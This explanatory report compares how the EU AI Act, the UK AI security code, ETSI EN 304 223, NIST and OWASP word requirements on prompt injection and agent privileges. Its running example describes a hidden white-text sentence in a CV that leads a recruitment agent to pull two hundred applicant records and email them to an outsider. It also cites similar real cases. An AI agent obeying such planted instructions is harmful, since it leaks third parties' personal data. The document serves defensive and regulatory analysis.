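# How AI security guidance words its requirements on prompt injection and agent privileges

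## Prompt injection, agent privileges and how to read a security requirement

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the text makes the model act against the intentions of its developer or user. The term dates from 2022, when the usual result was an embarrassing reply. Companies have since connected language models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, so an attack can now move files and money, and no known defence reliably stops it.

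Lawmakers and standards bodies have started to write rules that bear on the problem. The European Union has its AI Act, and the British government has a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which the European standards organisation ETSI used as the basis for a standard. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance. OWASP, an international community of software security practitioners, publishes ranked lists of risks. It put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications again in August 2026, although recorded incidents remain few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Some clauses in these texts oblige a company to build its system in a particular way, while others require only a documented risk assessment.

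### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the sequence so far, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A developer who builds an application on a model writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. The application combines these with the user's request and any documents the task needs, and the model receives everything as one sequence. Developers can insert markers to show where the instructions end and a document begins, and they can train the model to give the instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that the right wording can overcome.

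David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there are no "data" and no "instructions", only the next token. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, that an attacker can put instructions in the data because the two do not reach the model through separate channels.

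The two publications differ in how they treat the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's name straight into an SQL command, a visitor can type a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Vassilev and colleagues call the flaw behind prompt injection similar. David C agrees but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection can be reliably prevented. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or mark the untrusted part of the prompt. According to David C, these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the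 technology itself lacks, so they only make a successful attack less likely. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

A standard for websites can require parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection. Prompt injection has no equivalent measure, so anyone drafting a rule has to decide what to require instead.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something into a chatbot to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will retrieve later, such as a web page, a document or an email. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the user is then often the victim. They also note that an attacker can hide the text by putting it in a part of the page that people do not see, encoding it, or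 planting a short instruction that sends the model to a second page with the rest. Banning abusive users does little to stop indirect injection, because the user is innocent and the attacker may never have had an account.

### A hidden sentence in a CV

Indirect injection does the most harm to agents. An agent is software that lets a language model choose and carry out actions through tools. The software repeatedly sends the model a prompt, checks the output for a tool request, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt.

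David C illustrates indirect injection with a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview. In a fuller version of that case, used here as a running example, a company receives CVs from strangers and gives them to a recruitment agent. The agent reads each CV, scores the applicant against the vacancy, updates the applicant database and emails applicants and recruiters. Its account can read and edit every record in the database and send email to any address.

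The recruitment agent scores people, so it counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and high-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes tools that score or shortlist candidates as high-risk. A tool that only files CVs in a searchable database, or only acknowledges applications, can be exempt. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

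Now an applicant sends in a PDF with a sentence in white type on a white background at the foot of the second page. According to the sentence, the hiring manager wants the records of all applicants for this post sent to an outside address for an audit, and processing should then continue as normal. A recruiter who opened the file would see a blank margin.

The agent's software extracts the text of the PDF. The extraction discards colour, so the hidden sentence becomes a line like any other. The software joins the CV to the system prompt, the job description and the list of available tools, and passes everything to the model. The model learned in training that a search for records tends to follow a request for them, so it produces a call to the database tool. The software checks that the call has the right format and runs it under the agent's own account. The query is valid and the account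 has permission to make it, so the database returns two hundred records.

The next prompt contains those records and still includes the hidden sentence, and the model produces a call to the email tool with the outside address as the recipient and the records in the body. The mail server accepts the message. On the following pass, the agent scores the CV, saves the score and writes the recruiter an ordinary summary. Every component except the model did what its configuration allowed, and nobody stole a password or exploited a bug in the database.

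The example is invented, but it follows a documented pattern. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a flaw through which a hidden prompt in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak its user's data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a model in an email client that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and another that spreads the attack like a computer worm by sending the malicious text to everyone in the user's contact list.

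### Why privileges set the size of the damage

An agent's privileges are what it is technically able to read, change, send or run on other systems. Suppose the same CV reaches a recruitment agent whose account can open only the record of the applicant it is scoring. The database call now returns only the attacker's own record. If the agent instead keeps access to the whole database but can send only fixed templates with no free text, it may read two hundred records but cannot email them out. Limiting email to addresses already on file would be a weaker safeguard, because the attacker's address is on file as an applicant.

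The model is equally easy to fool in all these versions, but a fooled model can do less in the stricter ones. Some risk remains even in the strictest version, because an agent that scores CVs must be able to write a score, and a sentence hidden in a CV can still inflate it.

David C says that when a system calls tools based on a model's output, its designer should consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools. Security engineers have long called a component with high privileges a "confused deputy" when a less privileged party tricks it into acting on that party's behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He adds that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not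 suit a language model.

He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An anonymous applicant has no right to read other people's applications, so the recruitment agent shouldn't be able to read them either while it processes that applicant's CV. This goes further than least privilege, the long-established rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. Under least privilege, a company could argue that the agent's task includes comparing applicants and therefore needs the whole database.

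OWASP's specialists have come to much the same view. Steve Wilson, who founded its list for language-model applications, advised in an announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that security should start from the assumption that AI will sometimes be fooled, with enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. Vassilev and colleagues put this much more gently, saying that application designers "may" build on the assumption that injection is possible because current defences are incomplete. Whether a company has to do any of this depends on small words such as "may".

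### Shall, should and may

Standards bodies give verbs such as "shall" and "should" defined meanings. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, refers readers to ETSI's drafting rules for these meanings and bans "must" except in direct citation. "Shall" marks a requirement, and an organisation that departs from it cannot claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation may take another course and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible.

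A single provision can contain both requirements and recommendations. ETSI's provision 5.1.3-1 requires whoever builds or runs the system to carry out threat analysis and risk management ("shall"), but only recommends regular reviews of the threat model ("should"). A company that skips the reviews can still claim conformity.

EU legislation follows a different convention. Its articles impose duties with "shall". The recitals, numbered paragraphs before the articles that give the legislators' reasons, use "should". Courts consult recitals to interpret an article, but a recital creates no duty of its own, so its "should" is not a recommendation in ETSI's sense. NIST's taxonomy does not give these verbs defined meanings, and the "may" in the passage on designers means only that they have an option.

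Standards also distinguish normative text, which counts towards conformity, from informative text, which only helps to explain the standard. ETSI's provisions are normative. The introduction, where ETSI names indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, is informative. ETSI's separate guide with implementation examples is also informative, and the standard lists it among references "not required for conformance". Detailed advice in the guide can therefore carry less formal weight than a vague provision in the standard. Even "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only a company that has chosen to follow the standard or signed a contract requiring it.

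### Four kinds of clause

The verb determines how strongly a clause binds a company, and a separate set of four labels describes what the clause binds the company to do. The sample clauses are all invented and concern the recruitment agent.

A *design requirement* specifies how a company must build the system, for example, "The component that reads CVs shall have no access to the email tool." An assessor can check this from the configuration without attacking the system. This requirement is an example of architectural separation, in which the component that reads untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written or altered) cannot itself trigger privileged actions.

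An *outcome requirement* specifies a result but not how to achieve it, such as "No text in a CV shall cause the agent to disclose another applicant's data." Checking it requires trying attacks, and a hundred failed attempts do not rule out success on the next. Whether the requirement can be met can depend on whether it applies to the model or the whole system. Nobody could promise that a model will ignore every instruction in every CV, but a company can meet this requirement, whatever the model does, by keeping other applicants' data away from the component that reads CVs.

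A *process requirement* calls for an activity, regardless of the result. An example is "Before launch, the operator shall assess the risk of hidden instructions in CVs and record its findings." A company would comply with this even if it found the risk severe, recorded that finding and launched the agent unchanged.

*Open wording* does not specify a design, a checkable result or a definite activity. An example is "The operator shall take appropriate measures against malicious CVs." One reader will accept a phrase filter as appropriate, another will insist on full separation, and the clause does not settle which is right. Drafters still have reasons to write this way. A clause that names a technique can go out of date within a year or two, and a regulator can later give "appropriate" a firmer meaning through guidelines or decisions.

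Real clauses often carry two labels. "The agent shall have only the database access its tasks require, and the operator shall assess the risk of that access" joins a design requirement to a process requirement, much as ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 on permissions does. The first half shows that a design requirement can be loose. It limits access, but the company defines the tasks, so a company that wants the agent to answer questions about any applicant can truthfully say the agent needs every record. "The agent shall be able to read only the record of the applicant whose CV it is processing" is precise and rules out that claim.

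### The documents compared

Only the AI Act is law. It entered into force in August 2024, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027. A company can be presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. By October 2026 only one existed for the Act, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date. Following ETSI's standard therefore creates no such presumption, although national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

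Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy is voluntary and lacks the force of law. OWASP's two lists have no official status either. The newer one is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Document | Publisher | Current edition | Legal force | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | July 2024, amended July 2026 | Binding; high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 (listed uses, including recruitment) and 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems; some duties for deployers |
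| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | January 2025 | Voluntary | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | December 2025 | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity with the AI Act | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | NIST | March 2025 | Voluntary | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems |
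| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | August 2026 | None | Developers, architects, security teams and their heads |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, presented by Sotiropoulos and colleagues | OWASP | December 2025 | None | Builders and defenders of agents |

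## The EU AI Act: a legal duty of resilience

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and its paragraph 5 deals with attackers. That paragraph, three sentences long on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, mentions neither prompt injection nor agents. Whether a vendor must protect its recruitment agent against a doctored CV therefore depends on how regulators and courts interpret fairly general wording.

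### Resilience against whom?

Paragraph 5 begins with the requirement that high-risk systems "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to interfere with them by exploiting a weakness in the system. Taken alone, this is a strict requirement on outcomes. It lacks the qualifier in paragraph 4, which covers errors and faults and requires only that systems be "as resilient as possible". The duty applies to the whole system, not only the model, so a provider can meet it by limiting what a manipulated model can access.

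The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits indirect injection well, since the applicant has permission to send a CV but not to direct the agent. It fits direct injection less clearly. A recruiter who types an override into her own employer's agent has an account and a right to use it, and it is doubtful whether she is a third party. Recital 76, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya cites as background to Article 15, uses "malicious" where the article uses "unauthorised". This shifts the question from permission to intent, but the recruiter's position remains unclear.

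The interference must aim at the system's "use, outputs or performance". The hidden sentence in the CV qualifies because it changes a call to the email tool, which is an output of the model. An agent that lets a stranger's text steer a database query has a weakness, whatever its origin, and paragraph 5 explicitly mentions "model flaws". A vendor could not easily argue that the model has no vulnerability because it is meant to follow instructions.

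The next sentence requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This open wording softens the preceding duty, because a law that requires only appropriate measures can hardly require that no attack succeed. But it can also make the duty stricter where the risks are greater. A regulator could accept a simple filter on an agent that can open one record, and reject the same filter on an agent with access to the whole database and unrestricted use of email.

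The Act does not say how to judge what level is appropriate. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity by name. Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it tested and what level buyers can expect. The provider therefore has to tell the employer something about attacks, but it can choose which tests to run.

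Paragraph 5 ends with a list of attacks, and the technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. "Include" means the list is not exhaustive. "Where appropriate" lets a provider leave out measures that do not suit its system, and the Act has no test for when that is justified. For a recruitment tool, the provider alone first decides which measures are appropriate, because Article 43 lets it assess its own conformity without an outside body.

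### An attack without a category

The Act's list covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not name prompt injection, which is covered only if it falls under one of these headings or under the general duty. The closest match is adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

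CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a May 2026 draft from two of Europe's official standards organisations, is meant to support Article 15(5) and defines each attack the Article lists. The table applies these definitions to the hidden sentence in the CV, which fits them less neatly than it fits the Article's own wording.

| Heading in Article 15(5) | Definition in prEN 18282, shortened | Does the CV attack fit? |
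|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data used during operation or retrieval | Arguably, since the agent reads the CV during operation |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating the model's parameters, architecture, training or pre-trained components | No |
| Adversarial example | An input with a small perturbation that causes very different, unwanted behaviour | Poorly; an added instruction is not an obvious "perturbation" |
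| Model evasion | Altering the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Yes |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracting sensitive information, for instance about training data, model parameters or system prompts | Partly; applicants' records are not among the examples |
| Model flaw | A weakness in the model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits | It describes the weakness and not the attack |

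The general duty covers prompt injection, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by arguing that injection fits none of the listed categories. The choice of category matters more for how engineers respond. If they treat injection as model evasion, they will probably train the model on hostile inputs and measure how often it still fails. Treating it as a threat to confidentiality gives them more reason to ask why the agent can open two hundred records.

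### Articles 9 and 14, and the missing limit on privileges

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and test the AI system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Most of this is a process requirement, but the article also sets an order of preference. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then mitigate and control those it cannot eliminate.

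That order is the best argument in the Act for limiting an agent's privileges. Restricting the recruitment agent to one applicant's record is feasible and removes most of the danger to the other applicants' privacy, which is a fundamental right. A vendor that relied on a warning in the manual would struggle to justify skipping the design change. However, Article 9 does not mention access or permissions, and requires only that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9 also gives less support for limiting privileges where an attack harms only the company, for example by stealing its price list.

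Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The overseer must be able to spot anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These powers help little against the CV attack, which is over by the time the recruiter reads the agent's summary. She can reverse the applicant's score, but she cannot recall two hundred records from an outside mailbox. An approval step before each email would stop the attack if she read the message carefully. A regulator might say that an autonomous agent needs such a step, but the Act does not state this. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The Act has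 no equivalent rule for agents that send messages or change records.

No clause in the high-risk chapter limits what an agent can read, change, send or run. Recital 76 is the closest, advising providers to take "suitable measures, such as security controls" and to consider the underlying computer infrastructure where appropriate. Database permissions would count as such a control, but the advice appears only in a recital. The term "Agentic AI" appears in an annex that the European Union added to the Act in July 2026. The annex lists it as an example under a code for "other emerging AI technologies", which certification bodies use to state what kinds of system they are competent to assess.

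### Whom the duties bind, and from when

Article 15 binds the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If a software house sells the recruitment agent to an employer, the software house is the provider and the employer is a deployer. A deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. An employer that builds the agent for its own hiring is the provider and has the full duty.

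Article 25 also treats an employer as the provider of a high-risk system if it uses a general assistant that is not high-risk to score job applicants. The original supplier must then cooperate, which under the July 2026 amendments includes providing information about "known limitations and failure modes" and technical access for testing. A supplier is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. An employer whose supplier includes this restriction in its terms may therefore never learn how its off-the-shelf agent behaves under prompt injection.

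The amendments also changed the rules for companies that supply models, tools or components to the provider of a high-risk system. The two sides must agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Breaching this duty can now bring the same maximum fine as breaching a provider's main obligations, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

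As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to recruitment tools and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation often called the digital omnibus took effect. It postponed the rules to December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the omnibus, the exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy sold, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy can go on selling the same design. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15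 for years. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Connecting a scoring tool to email for the first time could well qualify, while an update that the vendor had planned and assessed from the start might not.

Article 55 contains a separate cybersecurity duty that already applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter has applied since August 2025, according to the timeline from European Parliament Research, and enforcement began in August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

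These providers must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying recital is mainly about leaks, theft and unauthorised access, though it also mentions the circumvention of safety measures. In the CV attack, nobody steals the model or breaks into the data centre, so the model's provider could meet this duty in full and the employer could still lose its records. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, which may well include prompt injection, but the purpose is to find risks on the scale of the whole Union. The Act lists the tools a model can use among the criteria for deciding whether it carries systemic risk, but this classification does not limit those tools.

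### What a harmonised standard would add

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that European product law often leaves detail to harmonised standards, which give a presumption of conformity only after publication in the Official Journal. A provider can choose another route, but then has to show from scratch that its measures are appropriate. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the aim is to make it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows.

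The draft standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is late. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The draft reached public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026. Germany's standards institute, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July and sold copies from €149.80. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The standard would then still have to be cited in the Official Journal.

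To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a national body that thinks the draft says too little about agents may have its objection addressed only after the first edition is in use. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission in late November for more openness about how these standards are developed.

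The draft does at least define both direct and indirect prompt injection, as attacks meant to influence a system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". A provider who follows the standard could hardly claim that Article 15 doesn't cover prompt injection.

Clause 10 covers the attacks from Article 15(5) in order, with subdivisions under each for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Language models come last, in clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)". That clause has no such subdivisions and, judging by the page numbers, is about a page long, while data poisoning gets two or more. The contents list has no heading for agents, tools or permissions.

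Two principles in the introduction suggest how strict the finished standard will be. First, a provider that finds a technique not reasonably attainable can use an alternative if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Second, the standard aims for an appropriate level of resilience and does not guarantee protection against every attack. Both principles are sensible given the state of the defences, but they mean that a vendor could follow the standard, justify its choices carefully and still sell an agent that a hidden sentence can steer. Much would depend on the clause on acceptance criteria, because the draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough.

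Another difficulty is that the draft covers only security problems specific to AI, and leaves conventional cybersecurity for the supporting infrastructure to other standards. Prompt injection is within this scope, but database account permissions are a conventional security measure. Those permissions determine whether the attacker obtains one record or two hundred. The draft defines a "control" as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack, which is broad enough to include permissions. But a vendor could also read the scope as a reason to deal with permissions elsewhere.

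ETSI's EN 304 223 is a finished European standard on AI security, but it does not give providers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 links that draft to the AI Act, but the Estonian catalogue links EN 304 223 to no directive or regulation. A provider can still use ETSI's provisions as evidence that its measures are appropriate, though an authority can disagree without having to rebut a presumption.

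High-risk AI systems can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. Under a paragraph that the omnibus added to Article 42, a high-risk system covered by both laws counts as meeting those requirements if it satisfies certain conditions. One is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer still has to address AI-specific security. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are closer to privilege limits than anything in Article 15. They include protection against unauthorised access, processing only the data that the product's purpose requires, and a design that limits the attack surface. But they are general product rules and have no provisions specific to language models. Their supporting standards are only starting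 to appear, with the first published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### The argument over neutral wording

Supporters of technology-neutral law argue that a statute should state the aim and leave the technique to texts that are easier to revise. The history of Article 15 supports this view. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a year before the term "prompt injection" existed. Its proposal listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Negotiators later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, but the list was still incomplete when the Act became law. The general duty of resilience, however, covers prompt injection without amendment.

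Neutral wording also allows for differences between systems. A fixed ban on combining CV access with email would work for a tool that only scores CVs, but not for an agent that needs email to arrange interviews.

The objection is that a provider cannot tell in advance which measures will suffice. The vendor of the recruitment agent could judge a phrase filter appropriate, sign its own declaration of conformity and learn two years later that a national authority requires separation. The uncertainty can also help a careless vendor, because the authority has to show that the filter was inappropriate and has no agreed benchmark for doing so.

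Lawmakers have largely accepted this objection. In the omnibus, the European Union blames late standards and slow preparations by national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and warns that without timely guidance member states may interpret the rules differently. In response, it delayed the high-risk rules but kept the wording of Article 15. That is defensible, because the problem is less the article itself than the lack of a standard or official guidance defining an adequate defence against injection.

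The omnibus shows how lawmakers can give more guidance without dictating a design. It bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. For systems not intended for this, the ban depends on whether they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That wording is also open, but a recital names suitable measures, including data cleaning, refusal training and prompt filters. It explains that measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. Article 15(5) has no such explanation. A similar passage on agents could name restricted permissions and architectural separation without making either compulsory.

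The Commission could explain in guidelines what Article 15 requires, but so far it has not. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission has promised separate guidance on the requirements. The consultation on the draft ran from 19 May to 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A summary in Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists "complex or agentic systems" among the topics. A vendor can use the draft to work out whether Article 15 applies to its agent, but not what it would have to build to comply.

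The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. It sets no date for them, although guidance on the overlap with product law is due by 1 August 2027. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but member states must take them into account when they lay down penalties and other enforcement measures.

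## The UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223

A vendor that finds Article 15 too general can turn to ETSI's EN 304 223, a finished standard with 72 provisions on AI security. It mentions prompt injection only once, in its introduction, and the relevant provisions cover attacks, permissions and logs in general terms. Almost all of their wording comes from the voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025.

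### From a British draft to a European standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its US counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023. In May 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code based on them in a consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT published the final version, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025, and the government then took it to ETSI as the basis for an international standard.

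ETSI published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, an article by Hall, a DSIT official, explains that turning a specification into a European standard requires a further round of comments and a ballot among national standards organisations. That round ran from September to December, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025.

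The provisions on attacks, permissions, oversight and logging hardly changed in either step. ETSI changed "may" to "can" in a clause on audit logs and added a few cross-references. It made larger changes to the material around the provisions. It linked the British roles to the AI Act, noting that a developer can be a provider under the Act and that a system operator (whoever deploys the system) can be a deployer. It also dropped the British glossary's entry on inference attacks, although one provision still mentions a type of inference attack.

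The status of the references also changed when the specification became a standard. The specification lists 21 publications as normative references, "necessary for the application" of the text, including OWASP's AI Exchange and the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. The standard lists the same publications as informative and has no normative references. Under the specification, an assessor could have argued that a threat model had to take account of NIST's taxonomy, though the argument was weak because no provision explained what to take from these publications. An assessor applying the standard can no longer make that argument.

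In the code, DSIT promised to update it to mirror ETSI's standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a notice from the technology industry's trade association, said in January 2026 that the update was due "soon". In May 2026, the code's page on the government website, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no revision since first publication. The government moved its cyber security team to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in July, and the team's September bulletin, DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), has no item on the code. The delay makes little difference for prompt injection because the relevant provisions of the code and the standard already match.

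### What respondents asked for

DSIT received 123 responses to its draft, about two-thirds of them from organisations, according to its *response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Of those who answered the question, 80% supported the plan for a code followed by a standard. Support for the draft's twelve principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

Opinion was more divided on whether the draft was detailed enough to improve security. Of the 107 who answered, 45% thought it was, 32% thought it was not and 23% did not know. Even among respondents who answered yes and gave reasons, the most common comment was a request for more detail, such as sub-provisions and implementation guidance. DSIT declined to add sub-provisions, citing the 45% support, which it wrongly called a "majority", and its wish to avoid making the code prescriptive. It commissioned a separate implementation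 guide instead.

Half of the 100 people who answered a later question thought the code was missing provisions. Much of this feedback concerned ethics, bias and safety, which DSIT considered outside the scope of a security code.

DSIT had some reason to keep the wording general. The code covers every kind of AI system, and a rule about tool calls would be irrelevant to a program that sorts photographs. DSIT also wanted the text to remain applicable as the technology changed. But the code is quite prescriptive in places. Developers who share model components must publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that others can check the components are genuine. The code also recommends recording the web address of each scraped page in the training data and when it was retrieved. DSIT could have been as precise about the text a model processes in use as it was about training data.

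The table compares the draft with the final wording, which is the same in the UK code and both ETSI texts apart from spelling and one cross-reference. The third column uses the numbering of the UK code and EN 304 223.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final wording | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstanding attacks | No provision | 2.2 / 5.1.2-2: systems "shall" be designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks | Outcome requirement |
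| Permissions | 2.5: only as functionality requires, and risk assessed; identities limited in scope and privilege; fail-safes if necessary | 2.6 / 5.1.2-6: only as functionality requires, and risk assessed | Loose design requirement plus process requirement |
| Threat modelling | 3.1.2: developers "shall" list attackers' motives and possible routes | 3.1 / 5.1.3-1: "shall" analyse threats; "should" address AI-specific attacks | Process requirement; the attacks are only a recommendation |
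| Superfluous functionality | 3.1.3: developers "shall" manage the risks of models with multiple functions | 3.1.2 / 5.1.3-1.2: the same duty, for superfluous functions | Open wording |
| Cost and risk tolerance | 3.5: operators "should seek to apply" controls | 3.1.3 / 5.1.3-1.3: operators "shall apply" controls | Open wording |
| Threats developers cannot resolve | 3.3: operators and end-users "shall" receive notice | 3.2 / 5.1.3-2: operators "shall" receive notice and pass it on to end-users | Process requirement |
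| Remaining risk | 3.6: "should recognise and accept" it, and monitor | 3.4 / 5.1.3-4: "should" monitor; a higher level of risk will remain | Process recommendation |
| Safeguards and oversight | 4.1: "shall" provide effective safeguards around outputs through non-AI components and processes | 4.1 / 5.1.4-1: "should" enable human oversight | Loose design recommendation |
| Oversight as a risk control | No provision | 4.3 / 5.1.4-3: "shall" build and verify technical measures for it | Loose design requirement, conditional |
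| Input checks | 5.4.1: "shall" apply checks and sanitisation when designing the model | 5.4.1 / 5.2.1-4.1: unchanged | Process requirement |
| Access control | 6.1: "shall adopt" appropriate controls | 6.1 / 5.2.2-1: "shall evaluate" frameworks and identify measures | Process requirement |
| Separation | 6.2: developers and operators "shall" segregate environments at threat boundaries | 6.3 / 5.2.2-3: developers "shall" separate development and tuning environments | Design requirement, for development only |
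| Logging | 12.1: "should" log all inputs and outputs | 12.1 / 5.4.2-1: "shall" log system and user actions | Process requirement |

### Named in the introduction, missing from the provisions

The introduction to ETSI EN 304 223 names indirect prompt injection in a sentence taken almost unchanged from the introduction to the UK code. Neither document mentions the attack again, and neither mentions direct prompt injection. The UK code's glossary defines "prompt" and "system prompt" but not "prompt injection", and ETSI's list of terms doesn't define prompt injection either.

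Provision 5.1.3-1 was the obvious place to address prompt injection, because it covers threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack its system. The provision recommends covering "AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference", all of which concern training data. ETSI defines data poisoning as adding malicious data to training datasets, and model inversion as working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. It doesn't define membership inference, which means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. A job applicant who puts a prompt injection in a CV does none of these things, since the model finished its training before the CV arrived.

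"Such as" leaves the list open, and a competent security team would add prompt injection to it. But the sentence is only a recommendation, so the vendor of the recruitment agent could still claim conformity with a threat model that covers the three named attacks and omits prompt injection, the attack most likely to hurt its customers.

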